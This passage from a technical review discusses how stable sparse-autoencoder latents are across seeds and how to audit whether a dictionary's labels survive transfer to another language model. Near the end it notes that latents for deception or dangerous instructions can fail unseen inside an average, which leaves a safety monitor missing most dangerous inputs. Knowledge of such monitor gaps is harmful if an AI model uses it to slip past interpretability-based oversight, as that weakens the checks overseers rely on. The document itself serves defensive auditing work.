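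Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more Pythia dictionaries. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of a match in each dictionary, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3 percent, would have no match. So some latents recur reliably, while others hardly ever do. Latents found in every dictionary tended to fire often and those found in only one tended to fire rarely, although some unmatched latents fired very often.

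The overlap also fell with more latents and with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK dictionaries did.

Many unmatched latents still have good labels. One had the explanation "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. The partner's explanation scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, but they found a significant number of well-explained latents that only one dictionary contained. A native dictionary therefore omits some of what the target model represents, so the lack of a native latent for country names in case citations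 is no evidence against a transferred latent with that label.

Two dictionaries can look more alike because they started from the same values. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. A match rate between its base and chat dictionaries may therefore be too high to compare with rates for dictionaries trained from different seeds.

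### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent $i$ in one dictionary, they counted the share of the $N = 95$ others that contained a similar decoder vector:

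$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The type of SAE made a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 at layer 7 show.

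| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The share of unstable latents also depends on the layer. With TopK dictionaries of the same size, 22 percent of latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3 percent at layer 10. A seed comparison from one layer, or for one type of SAE, therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. More training reduced the unstable share in the main setting, but it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

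Gerasimov and colleagues next tested which latents the reconstruction depends on. They switched off either a random set of stable latents or a set of unstable ones four times as large. They made the unstable set larger because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents barely lowered explained variance and only modestly worsened next-token prediction when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. Removing the smaller stable set did much more harm in both tests.

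The explanations of stable and unstable latents also differ. Among latents with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 percent for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1 and 32.0 percent. Typical unstable latents respond to words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr", while typical stable ones respond to phrases such as "no longer" or to words about peace and calm. A language model given only the explanations told the two groups apart with 88 percent accuracy.

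Stability across seeds also reveals a problem that explanation scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any latents recurred across seeds, although many had high detection scores.

### Subspaces that recur

A latent that appears with one seed but not another may still capture real structure in the model. When several features lie in a space with few dimensions, SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different sets of directions that together cover the same space. Similarly, a position on a map can be given as distances east and north or along any other pair of axes.

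To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues took the decoder vectors of the unstable latents in one dictionary $a$ and found the $r$ directions that best summarise them. They then measured how much of the unstable latents' vectors $X_s$ in another dictionary $s$ lies in the space spanned by those directions:

$$\frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2},$$

where $P_a(r)$ projects onto that space and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. The result was close to what the same number of directions achieved in dictionary $s$ when they came from $s$ itself. So the unstable latents of different seeds occupy much the same subspace, even though they rarely match one by one.

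The subspace isn't small, however. The unstable latents had an effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions they use, of 0.59 to 0.65 times the model's width, compared with about 0.81 for stable latents. In GPT-2, the unstable latents therefore use about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59 percent of the squared length of arbitrary vectors, so a high value of this measure needs to be compared with a random baseline.

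An artificial example shows that the proposed mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features recurred in nearly every dictionary, but those in the plane recurred only about 25 percent of the time. The dictionaries still recovered the shared subspace better than chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises the same way.

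A transferred latent may have no one-to-one match in the native dictionary for at least two reasons. The native dictionary may lack the information, or it may spread the information over several latents with different labels. In the second case, the transferred latent can still be a valid detector, but its label can't simply be copied to the nearest native latent.

Measuring stability directly takes many training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predict it from a single run, using six statistics such as a latent's firing frequency and mean activation. The best single predictor was the mean cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The researchers were surprised that latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Together, the six statistics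 correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent 87 percent of the time. Someone with only one native dictionary could use such a predictor to guess which of its latents would survive a change of seed.

### Why the published figures disagree

Two GPT-2 dictionaries share 75 percent of their latents on average, compared with 42 percent for Pythia dictionaries. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 dictionaries are far more consistent, but the averaging method doesn't explain it. The GPT-2 figure is the average rate at which a latent reappears in other runs, which equals the average share of latents that two dictionaries have in common.

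The methods differ mainly in their matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues also let several latents share one partner, but one-to-one matching gave them almost the same set of matched latents. The experiments also used different models, locations in the network, dictionary sizes, texts and amounts of training. Nobody has separated the effects of all these choices.

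Two further studies use other measures. Lim and colleagues trained three dictionaries with 64 active latents per token on Pythia-70m and counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in both of the other two. *Position* reports the mean cosine after one-to-one matching, which doesn't determine the share of latents that pass the 0.7 rule. A mean of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8 and passes, or that half the pairs have 1.0 and pass while the other half have 0.6 and fail.

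| Study | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7, averaged over runs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| *Position* | Pythia-160M | Mean decoder cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |

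Applying several matching rules to the same dictionaries shows the effect of the rule most clearly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 83 percent of latents, but only 29 percent also had both cosines above 0.7. For a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens, the figures were 67 and 2 percent, although it preserved the model's next-token predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token dictionary. These dictionaries differ in the amount of training data, not the seed. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same latent number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries started from the same initial weights.

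*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the looser and stricter measures separately, which makes comparison easier. A study of transferred dictionaries should also report them separately, and it should apply the same rule to the transferred dictionary as to the pair of dictionaries trained with different seeds.

The figures in these seed studies may also be too optimistic as a baseline. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order in every run, which Lim and colleagues think makes latents easier to match. A source dictionary and a native dictionary usually differ in training text as well as seed, so they would probably share fewer latents even if the two models were identical.

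### Do matched latents do the same thing?

Two latents can have similar decoder vectors and still fire on different text, so Lim and colleagues also compared the activations of their matched latents. With 64 active latents per token, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03. The 0.7 rule therefore matched latents that detect the same thing, at least in those models. Lim and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the latents have the same effect on the model.

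Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effect directly, but in vision encoders (DINOv2 and SigLIP), which turn images into vectors. For each of 2,560 matched pairs per setting, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the latent's match in a dictionary trained from another seed. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two changes, the output error is

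$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over the test images. A pair passes if this is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the changes is at most half the size of the first change.

The share of pairs that passed was 12 percent at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 percent at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 percent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. No pair passed in two controls, one with decoder vectors frozen at random values and one with the matches shuffled among the trained latents. One pair passed in a third control, which used dictionaries trained on artificial Gaussian data. The matches therefore carry information about a latent's effect, but many are not good enough to substitute one latent for the other.

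The 0.7 rule alone didn't identify the good pairs. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 208 of them failed. Li also tried to find out whether matched latents keep their meaning, but couldn't tell because too few of them could be named from object annotations. The percentages may not carry over to language models.

### The layer error

Li's output test needs a run through the later layers for every latent. A cheaper test compares what the two latents add at the layer where the dictionary reads. On token $t$, the first latent adds $f_t\,d$ and its match adds $f'_t\,d'$, where $f_t$ and $f'_t$ are activations and $d$ and $d'$ are decoder vectors of length 1. The layer error is the squared difference between these contributions relative to the size of the first:

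$$E = \frac{\sum_t \|f'_t d' - f_t d\|^2}{\sum_t \|f_t d\|^2}
= \frac{\sum_t f_t'^2 + \sum_t f_t^2 - 2\,(d \cdot d')\sum_t f_t f'_t}{\sum_t f_t^2}.$$

Three quantities determine the result:

$$c = d \cdot d', \qquad r = \frac{\|f'\|}{\|f\|}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_t f_t f'_t}{\|f\|\,\|f'\|}.$$

The first is the cosine between the directions, the second is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes, and the third is the cosine between the two lists of activations. (For latents that rarely fire, $\rho$ is close to the correlation used in the token-by-token comparison.) Since $\sum_t f_t f'_t = \rho\,r\,\|f\|^2$, the formula becomes

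$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Li uses the same limit of 0.25 as for the output. If the activations have the same overall size ($r = 1$), the error is $2 - 2c\rho$. A pair with $c = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.8$ has an error of $2 - 1.44 = 0.56$ and fails, although both cosines look high. A pair with $c = 0.97$ and $\rho = 0.95$ has an error of $2 - 1.843 \approx 0.16$ and passes.

At equal size, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.875. At the most favourable size, $r = c\rho$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so the product must still be at least about 0.866. A decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore always fails, even if the two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength.

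In Li's three settings, the layer error wrongly predicted the output test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the later layers. One wrong prediction, for a pair with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, persisted on a fresh set of images. The output test is still necessary for an edit whose final effect matters.

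The formula also applies to direct reuse, with $f$ taken from the source model and $f'$ from the target on the same tokens. The decoder vector is unchanged, so $c = 1$ and the error depends only on the activations. The latent that swapped Socrates for San Francisco still fires on half of its original tokens. If all its activations are equally strong, then $\rho = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and the error is 1, the same as if the latent had stopped firing.

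However, a latent that fires on the same tokens but 60 percent more strongly has an error of $(1.6 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ and also fails, even though its label still fits. $\rho$ and $r$ should therefore be reported separately, so that a change of strength isn't mistaken for a change of subject. If the models have different widths, their decoder vectors have different numbers of entries, so $c$ is undefined and only $\rho$ and $r$ can be used.

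A low layer error is also weaker evidence about the output after a transfer than it was in Li's experiments. There, both contributions passed through the same later layers, whereas in a transfer they pass through the later layers of two different models, which may use the same contribution differently.

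## How many latents must survive before the dictionary counts as the same feature set?

Checking latents one at a time gives a survival rate, the share that pass a stated set of checks after transfer. Claiming that a whole dictionary has transferred requires a minimum survival rate. A search found no published minimum, though one may exist. Researchers have published thresholds for single latents, such as the clarity of 0.9 that Ognev and colleagues required of a label, but even these vary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) treated two latents as similar if their decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 in GPT-2 but only 0.4 in Gemma 2 2B, and they chose both values after exploring the data.

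Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how much two dictionaries differ and trace the difference to individual latents, but they don't set a cutoff for counting the dictionaries as the same feature set. They add that a close correspondence doesn't by itself establish that two latents mean the same thing.

### Candidate pass marks

The strictest rule requires nearly all latents to pass. This suits people who may look up any of the labels. With 12,000 latents, even a survival rate of 95 percent leaves 600 wrong labels, and the user doesn't know which they are.

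However, a dictionary may fail this rule even on its source model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and some could only occur with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Every feature was a direction, as SAEs are designed to assume, yet no type of SAE scored perfectly. The source model's pass rate is therefore a better reference point than 100 percent. If 80 percent of labels pass on fresh text in the source and 76 percent in the target, the pass rate has fallen by only 4 percentage points.

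Another possible standard is the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds. It seems unfair to demand more agreement across two models than retraining the dictionary gives on one. But this overlap depends heavily on the set-up. It was 42 percent in one of the experiments described earlier and 94 percent in a control by Leask and colleagues with 3,072 latents.

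The comparison of seeds showed that a latent can have a correct label even if it has no counterpart in another dictionary. The overlap between seeds is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing a transferred dictionary with a native one, but not for deciding whether the old labels are still correct.

One could also require that the surviving latents carry most of the activation, or most of what the model needs to predict the next token. Zhang and Wang argue that counting all latents equally is fragile because a few are used so much. They measure a latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input $x$:

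$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

In one set of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the 30 most frequent latents supplied a median of 13 percent of the activation. A wrong label distorts many explanations if it is on one of these latents, but may never matter on a rare one. Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this view, since the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the dictionary's performance in reconstruction and prediction.

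The weakness of this standard is that a small part of the activation can have a large effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation had this effect in only 5 percent.

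Predictive scores avoid this problem. By that standard, the base dictionaries in *DLM-Scope* pass at every layer tested except the deepest, but the scores don't test the latents' labels.

Finally, one could check only the latents that someone will rely on, as Kazei did with the refusal latent. This is sensible for a monitor or an edit that uses three latents, because the thousands of others don't affect the result.

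But this approach needs a list of latents in advance, and a dictionary is most useful when no such list exists. Shi and colleagues report that, across 500 named concepts, five supervised methods detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. (For Gemma 2 2B, the test used a base-model dictionary on the chat version because no matching one was available, so transfer may have reduced the SAE's accuracy.) A dictionary's advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Someone exploring the target model this way may come across any latent, so they learn little from checking only three.

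### Is there a right number of latents?

The standards above, except for the short list, assume that counting latents is meaningful. Leask and colleagues question this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If latents were canonical, a survival rate would measure how many features two models share.

One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing something. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the latents with no close counterpart reduced the error by about 10 percent.

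"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken into smaller features, by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 units and used about four per latent, yet it explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into units that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

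In a toy example from the paper, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that only one latent has to fire for a blue square instead of two. If a target model no longer represents blue, the small dictionary keeps five of its six latents, a survival rate of 83 percent, while the large one keeps six of nine, or 67 percent, even though the source and target models are the same in both cases.

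The evidence against atomicity is incomplete. Shi and colleagues point out that reconstructing decoder vectors with a meta-SAE doesn't test when latents fire or what they do, so we still don't know how the model itself divides its concepts. The experiments also cover only two language models.

The survival rate of a particular dictionary is well defined even if its latents aren't canonical. Under direct reuse, the list of latents is fixed, so one can test whether each label still holds. But a survival rate of 67 percent doesn't mean that two models share 67 percent of their features, and rates for dictionaries of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, and it makes sense to choose the required survival rate the same way.

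### Which latents and checks to count

Latents that are dead in the source model can raise or lower the survival rate, depending on how they are counted. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents, of which 4,000 never fire in the source model. If 7,440 of the 12,000 live latents pass, the survival rate is 62 percent. Dividing by all 16,000 lowers it to 46.5 percent. Also counting the dead latents as unchanged, because they are still dead after transfer, raises it to 71.5 percent.

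Counting latents that never fire in either model as survivors can greatly inflate the survival rate. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), only 50 of 4,096 latents ever fired. If the other 4,046 also never fired in the second model and counted as survivors, the survival rate would be at least 98.8 percent, even if all 50 active latents had changed. The paper compares the sets of latents active in different tasks and finds a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.906, but warns that the small number of active latents may inflate this figure.

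It is best to calculate the survival rate over latents that fire in the source model and to report the dead ones separately, including any that start to fire in the target.

The rule for combining checks matters just as much. If four independent checks each pass 90 percent of latents, the share that passes all four is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

Real checks are rarely independent, so if a study reports only that 90 percent of latents pass each of four checks, the share that passes all four could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if the same latents fail every check, and 60 percent if no latent fails more than one. If the checks were independent, about 95 percent would pass at least three of the four.

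Some checks also test meaning more directly than others. A latent can fire three times as often and still fit its label, but a failed label test on a fair sample of passages is direct evidence that the label doesn't fit. It therefore makes sense to treat changes in frequency, silence and density as reasons to look closer, and to base the decision on the passage and label tests. Evaluators should fix this rule, like the other pass criteria, before anyone sees the results.

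### A worked audit

Testing every latent thoroughly is expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate the survival rate. Suppose an auditor draws 400 of the 12,000 live latents and 248 pass. The estimated rate is 62 percent, and its 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400}} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 5 points. The margin would be nearly the same for a dictionary of a million latents, since it depends mainly on the size of the sample. Halving it takes 1,600 latents.

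The checks themselves make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly fail 10 percent of good latents and wrongly pass 5 percent of bad ones. If $p$ is the true share of good latents, the observed rate should be

$$0.62 = 0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1 - p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.62 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

The corrected survival rate is 67 percent. Dividing by 0.85 also widens the margin, to 5.6 points.

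This correction improves the overall rate but doesn't identify which results were wrong. With these error rates, about 7 of the 248 latents that passed are bad, and about 27 of the 152 that failed are good. A label that passed is therefore fairly safe to use, but an important latent that failed is worth testing again.

The auditor has to measure the checks' error rates. Running the same checks on the source model with fresh text shows how often an unchanged latent fails. Giving latents the labels of other latents with similar firing frequencies shows how often a wrong label passes. With 200 latents in each control, uncertainty in the error rates raises the margin of error from 5.6 to about 6.6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 60 and 74 percent.

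Randomly exchanged labels are easy to catch, however. A judge will rarely accept "cooking" for a latent that responds to court rulings, but may well accept "contract law" for one that has moved to criminal law. If the checks wrongly pass 30 percent of such latents instead of 5, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} \approx 0.53.$$

The correction now lowers the rate instead of raising it. A control that swaps labels between related latents gives a more conservative error rate. Reporting both corrected figures shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of control.

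Some latents may also have fired too rarely to test. If 60 of the 152 that didn't pass were untested for this reason, the pass rate among tested latents is 248 of 340, or 73 percent. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 62 percent, if all 60 would fail, to 77 percent, if all would pass. Leaving out the untested latents without saying so would hide the ones we know least about.

### Weighting latents by use

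The audit counts every latent equally. The invented numbers below show what can happen if it weights them by activation instead. Both cases have the same 248 passes, and the rates are uncorrected.

| Latents, grouped by use | Share of activation | Number in sample | Passes if rare latents fail more | Passes if common latents fail more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 50% | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Middle | 40% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
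| Least used | 10% | 280 | 150 | 182 |
| Survival rate, unweighted | | 400 | 62% | 62% |
| Survival rate, weighted by activation | | | 82% | 46% |

With a pass mark of 70 percent, the unweighted rate fails in both cases, while the weighted rate passes in one and falls far below the mark in the other. The weighted rates are also less certain, with margins of error of about 7 and 11 points, because half of their weight rests on 20 latents. Sampling more of the most used latents and adjusting the weights to match would reduce these margins.

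Rare latents seem more likely to fail than frequent ones, because Ognev and colleagues found disagreement among rare latents when they compared four models. But an offset that makes a few dozen latents dense could cause frequent latents to fail more.

Suvorikova and colleagues show how much weighting can matter. They trained five dictionaries of 64 latents on a tiny language model, using different seeds, and compared how much the dictionaries differed on stories about family and on stories about animals. When all latents counted equally, the difference between the topics was 1.5 standard errors and could easily have been chance. When latents counted in proportion to their energy (mean squared activation), the difference was 15 standard errors. The researchers caution that the two versions measure different quantities, so the larger number doesn't make energy weighting the better test.

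The same experiment shows that a weighted rate depends on the text, because different topics activate different latents. These changes in the weights accounted for about 64 percent of the difference between the topics, and changes in how similarly the latents fired accounted for the other 36 percent. A survival rate weighted by use on web pages may therefore not apply to conversations.

Rare latents can still matter in a weighted comparison. On three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues sorted latents by energy and split them into groups with about 50, 40 and 10 percent of the total. The group with 10 percent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the disagreement between seeds, compared with 16 to 29 percent for the group with half the energy. These figures come from dictionaries for the same model, so the pattern could differ after a transfer. Reporting the pass rate for each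 group, as in the table above, lets readers apply their own weights.

### When checks disagree about one latent

The pattern of a latent's passes and failures often points to a cause, so averaging its scores hides the most useful information. The table lists common patterns, each with a test that can help confirm the explanation.

| Pattern in the target model | Likely cause | What to test next |
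|---|---|---|
| Fires much more often, but the label still fits | The model uses the feature more, or the effective threshold is lower | Recentre the activations, then compare precision at the source's frequency |
| Same frequency, but different passages and a failed label | The latent responds to a new subject | Write a new label and score it on both models |
| Few shared top examples, but a high correlation and a label that fits | Many near-equal activations at the top | Check whether the source's top examples still activate the latent |
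| Never fires, but its pre-activation is still highest on the right passages | An offset, a higher effective threshold or competition in a TopK dictionary | Recentre, or use a fixed threshold |
| Fires almost everywhere, but the strongest examples fit the label | A constant offset added to a real signal | Subtract the difference between the models' means |
| The top examples fit, but the detection score falls | Weaker activations have moved to other text | Sample passages from all levels of activation |
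| The passages agree, but the label fails in both models | The label was poor before the transfer | Relabel the latent using both models |
| The passages and label pass, but the effect on the output differs | Later layers use the direction differently | Amplify and remove the latent in both models |
| All checks pass, but no single native latent matches | The native dictionary divides the feature among several latents | Compare the latent with a group of native latents |

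Measures can disagree without either being faulty. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors yet never fire together, or always fire together yet have decoder vectors at right angles, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the decoder directions agreed at 98 percent by cosine even though direct reuse between seeds failed. The same dictionary explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with a matching mean and covariance, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the input contains any features.

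Agreement on passages and agreement on effects have a more definite relation. For small changes, one can approximate the later layers by a matrix $J$ that turns a change in the activation into a change in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues use this to compare latents within one model. For a latent with an unchanged decoder vector $d$ in two models with the same output vocabulary, the same algebra gives

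$$\text{similarity of effects} = \rho \times \cos(J_S\,d,\; J_T\,d),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the latent's activations in the two models, as in the layer error. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a cosine of 0.5, the effects have a similarity of only 0.45. In this approximation, the effects can never be more similar than the activations. A latent that fires on different text in the target has therefore failed for editing as well, but one that fires on the same text still needs an intervention test.

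The last row of the table is easy to mistake for a failure. Suppose a transferred latent responds to all contracts, while the native dictionary has one latent for rental contracts and another for employment contracts. If each covers half of the original latent's energy, the activation similarity between each of them and the original is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. If four native latents split the energy equally, each similarity would be 0.5. A search for the best single match would therefore give a mediocre score even though the native dictionary covers the subject completely.

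Correspondence can also be one-sided. In the tiny model, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from different seeds that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned nearly 99 percent of the narrower latent's energy to the broader one, but the shared part made up only 55 percent of the broader latent's energy. Calling the two latents "the same" would therefore be misleading for the broader one, even though it would be almost right for the narrower one.

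If further tests don't resolve a disagreement, the latent should be judged by its planned use. A latent that activates on the right passages but has a different effect on the model can be used for monitoring but not for editing. Recording the result as "passes for detection only" is more useful than giving it a single pass or fail.

### Small groups that an average hides

Suppose 30 of the 12,000 live latents concern deception, dangerous instructions and similar subjects. If all 30 fail, the survival rate falls by only a quarter of a percentage point. A random sample of 400 latents would contain one of the 30 on average, and none 36 percent of the time. An audit could therefore find a high survival rate even if the dictionary is useless for safety monitoring.

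Latents on related subjects may well fail together, because they can depend on the same part of the activation space. Transfer can also be uneven. Chen and colleagues' steering directions worked for German but not for Greek. Across languages, their success rates relative to the larger model's own directions clustered near 0 and near 1, so the average described few of the languages.

Auditors can avoid sampling error for the important latents by listing them before the audit and testing every one, though the checks can still be wrong about individual latents. A list of 30 latents is short enough that auditors can use more passages for each, read them by hand and test the latent's effect on the output.

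A monitor also needs to be tested on examples chosen without using the latent's activations. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B that detects words beginning with S but doesn't activate on "short", because another latent has absorbed that case. Its top examples all fit the label, so reading them wouldn't reveal the gap. For a latent meant to detect dangerous instructions, the auditor should collect such instructions independently and measure what share of them activate it in each model. If the share falls from 80 to 30 percent after transfer, the monitor misses most dangerous instructions, even if every remaining activation is correct.

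### Features the dictionary misses

Even if every latent survives, the dictionary may not describe the target model completely. Fine-tuning might have added features that no source latent detects, and a stitched dictionary misses any feature outside the subspace it can read. The survival rate doesn't measure these gaps because it covers only latents already in the dictionary. Zhang and Wang list completeness as one of five requirements for a good set of units, along with no duplicates, one meaning per unit, no dead units, and few units active on any input.

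Latents can also become duplicates after a transfer. Two latents labelled "rental contracts" and "employment contracts" might both start responding to contracts in general. A lenient judge would pass both, although the dictionary can no longer distinguish the two subjects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure duplication on artificial data by finding the closest true feature for each latent and counting how many different features appear. If 100 latents have only 80 different closest features, their uniqueness is 0.8. The true features of a language model are unknown, but scoring each label on related latents, as described earlier, can also reveal duplicates.

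Leask and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to look for missing features. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the most similar latents in a 768-latent dictionary had a decoder cosine with it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 2.70 on text where the "make sure" latent didn't fire and 3.29 where it did. This increase of 0.59, compared with only 0.29 for the larger dictionary, suggests that the smaller dictionary lacked something specific to that text.

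To apply this to a transfer, one needs a native dictionary for the target:

1. Find native latents that don't resemble any transferred latent, or any small group of them.
2. Compare both dictionaries' errors on passages where each of these native latents fires and where it doesn't.
3. Add the native latents to the transferred dictionary and measure whether reconstruction and next-token prediction improve.
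4. Repeat the procedure on the source model, using a second dictionary trained there from another seed.

The control in step 4 is essential because dictionaries miss features even in the model they were trained on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs always have fewer latents than a language model has features. We need to know whether the transferred dictionary misses more features in the target than it did in the source, and whether the missing features matter. For someone studying a chat model, missing native latents about refusals or the model's own role in a conversation would matter, even if adding them barely improved the average reconstruction.

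### Matching the claim to the evidence

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature, ranging from the claim that a model's activations contain information about it to the claim that an account of it predicts new behaviour. They stress that evidence for one claim need not support another. For a transferred dictionary, the most useful distinction is among three claims.

The claim that a label still holds after transfer is about a single latent. Testing it requires sampling passages from the latent's full range of activations in both models, scoring the old label and a newly written one on those passages, and comparing the latent with others on related subjects. If someone will use the latent for editing, it also requires an intervention. The dictionary's survival rate isn't needed for this claim and can't replace these tests.

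To claim that most labels hold, an auditor needs a random sample of live latents, a stated rule for combining the checks, and measured error rates for those checks. A natural criterion is that the whole plausible range for the share of labels that hold lies above 50 percent. If the checks wrongly pass 5 percent of bad latents, the range in the worked audit is 60 to 74 percent, which meets the criterion. If they wrongly pass 30 percent, the estimate falls to 53 percent and the range extends below 50 percent, so the audit no longer meets it. The claim also applies only to the text, layer and weighting used in the audit.

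For a dictionary to count as the same feature set after transfer, its survival rate should be close to the rate the same checks give on the source model. Each important group of latents should also pass on its own, and different latents should still detect different things. A search of the target model should find no important features that the dictionary captures in the source but misses in the target. A survival rate of 67 percent, after correcting for errors in the checks, doesn't meet this standard because about a third of the latents have changed.

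Evidence from reconstruction and prediction supports a different claim, which Shi and colleagues call functional substitution. A team with only this evidence can reasonably report that the dictionary works as a substitute on the tested text, but should treat the old labels as untested.
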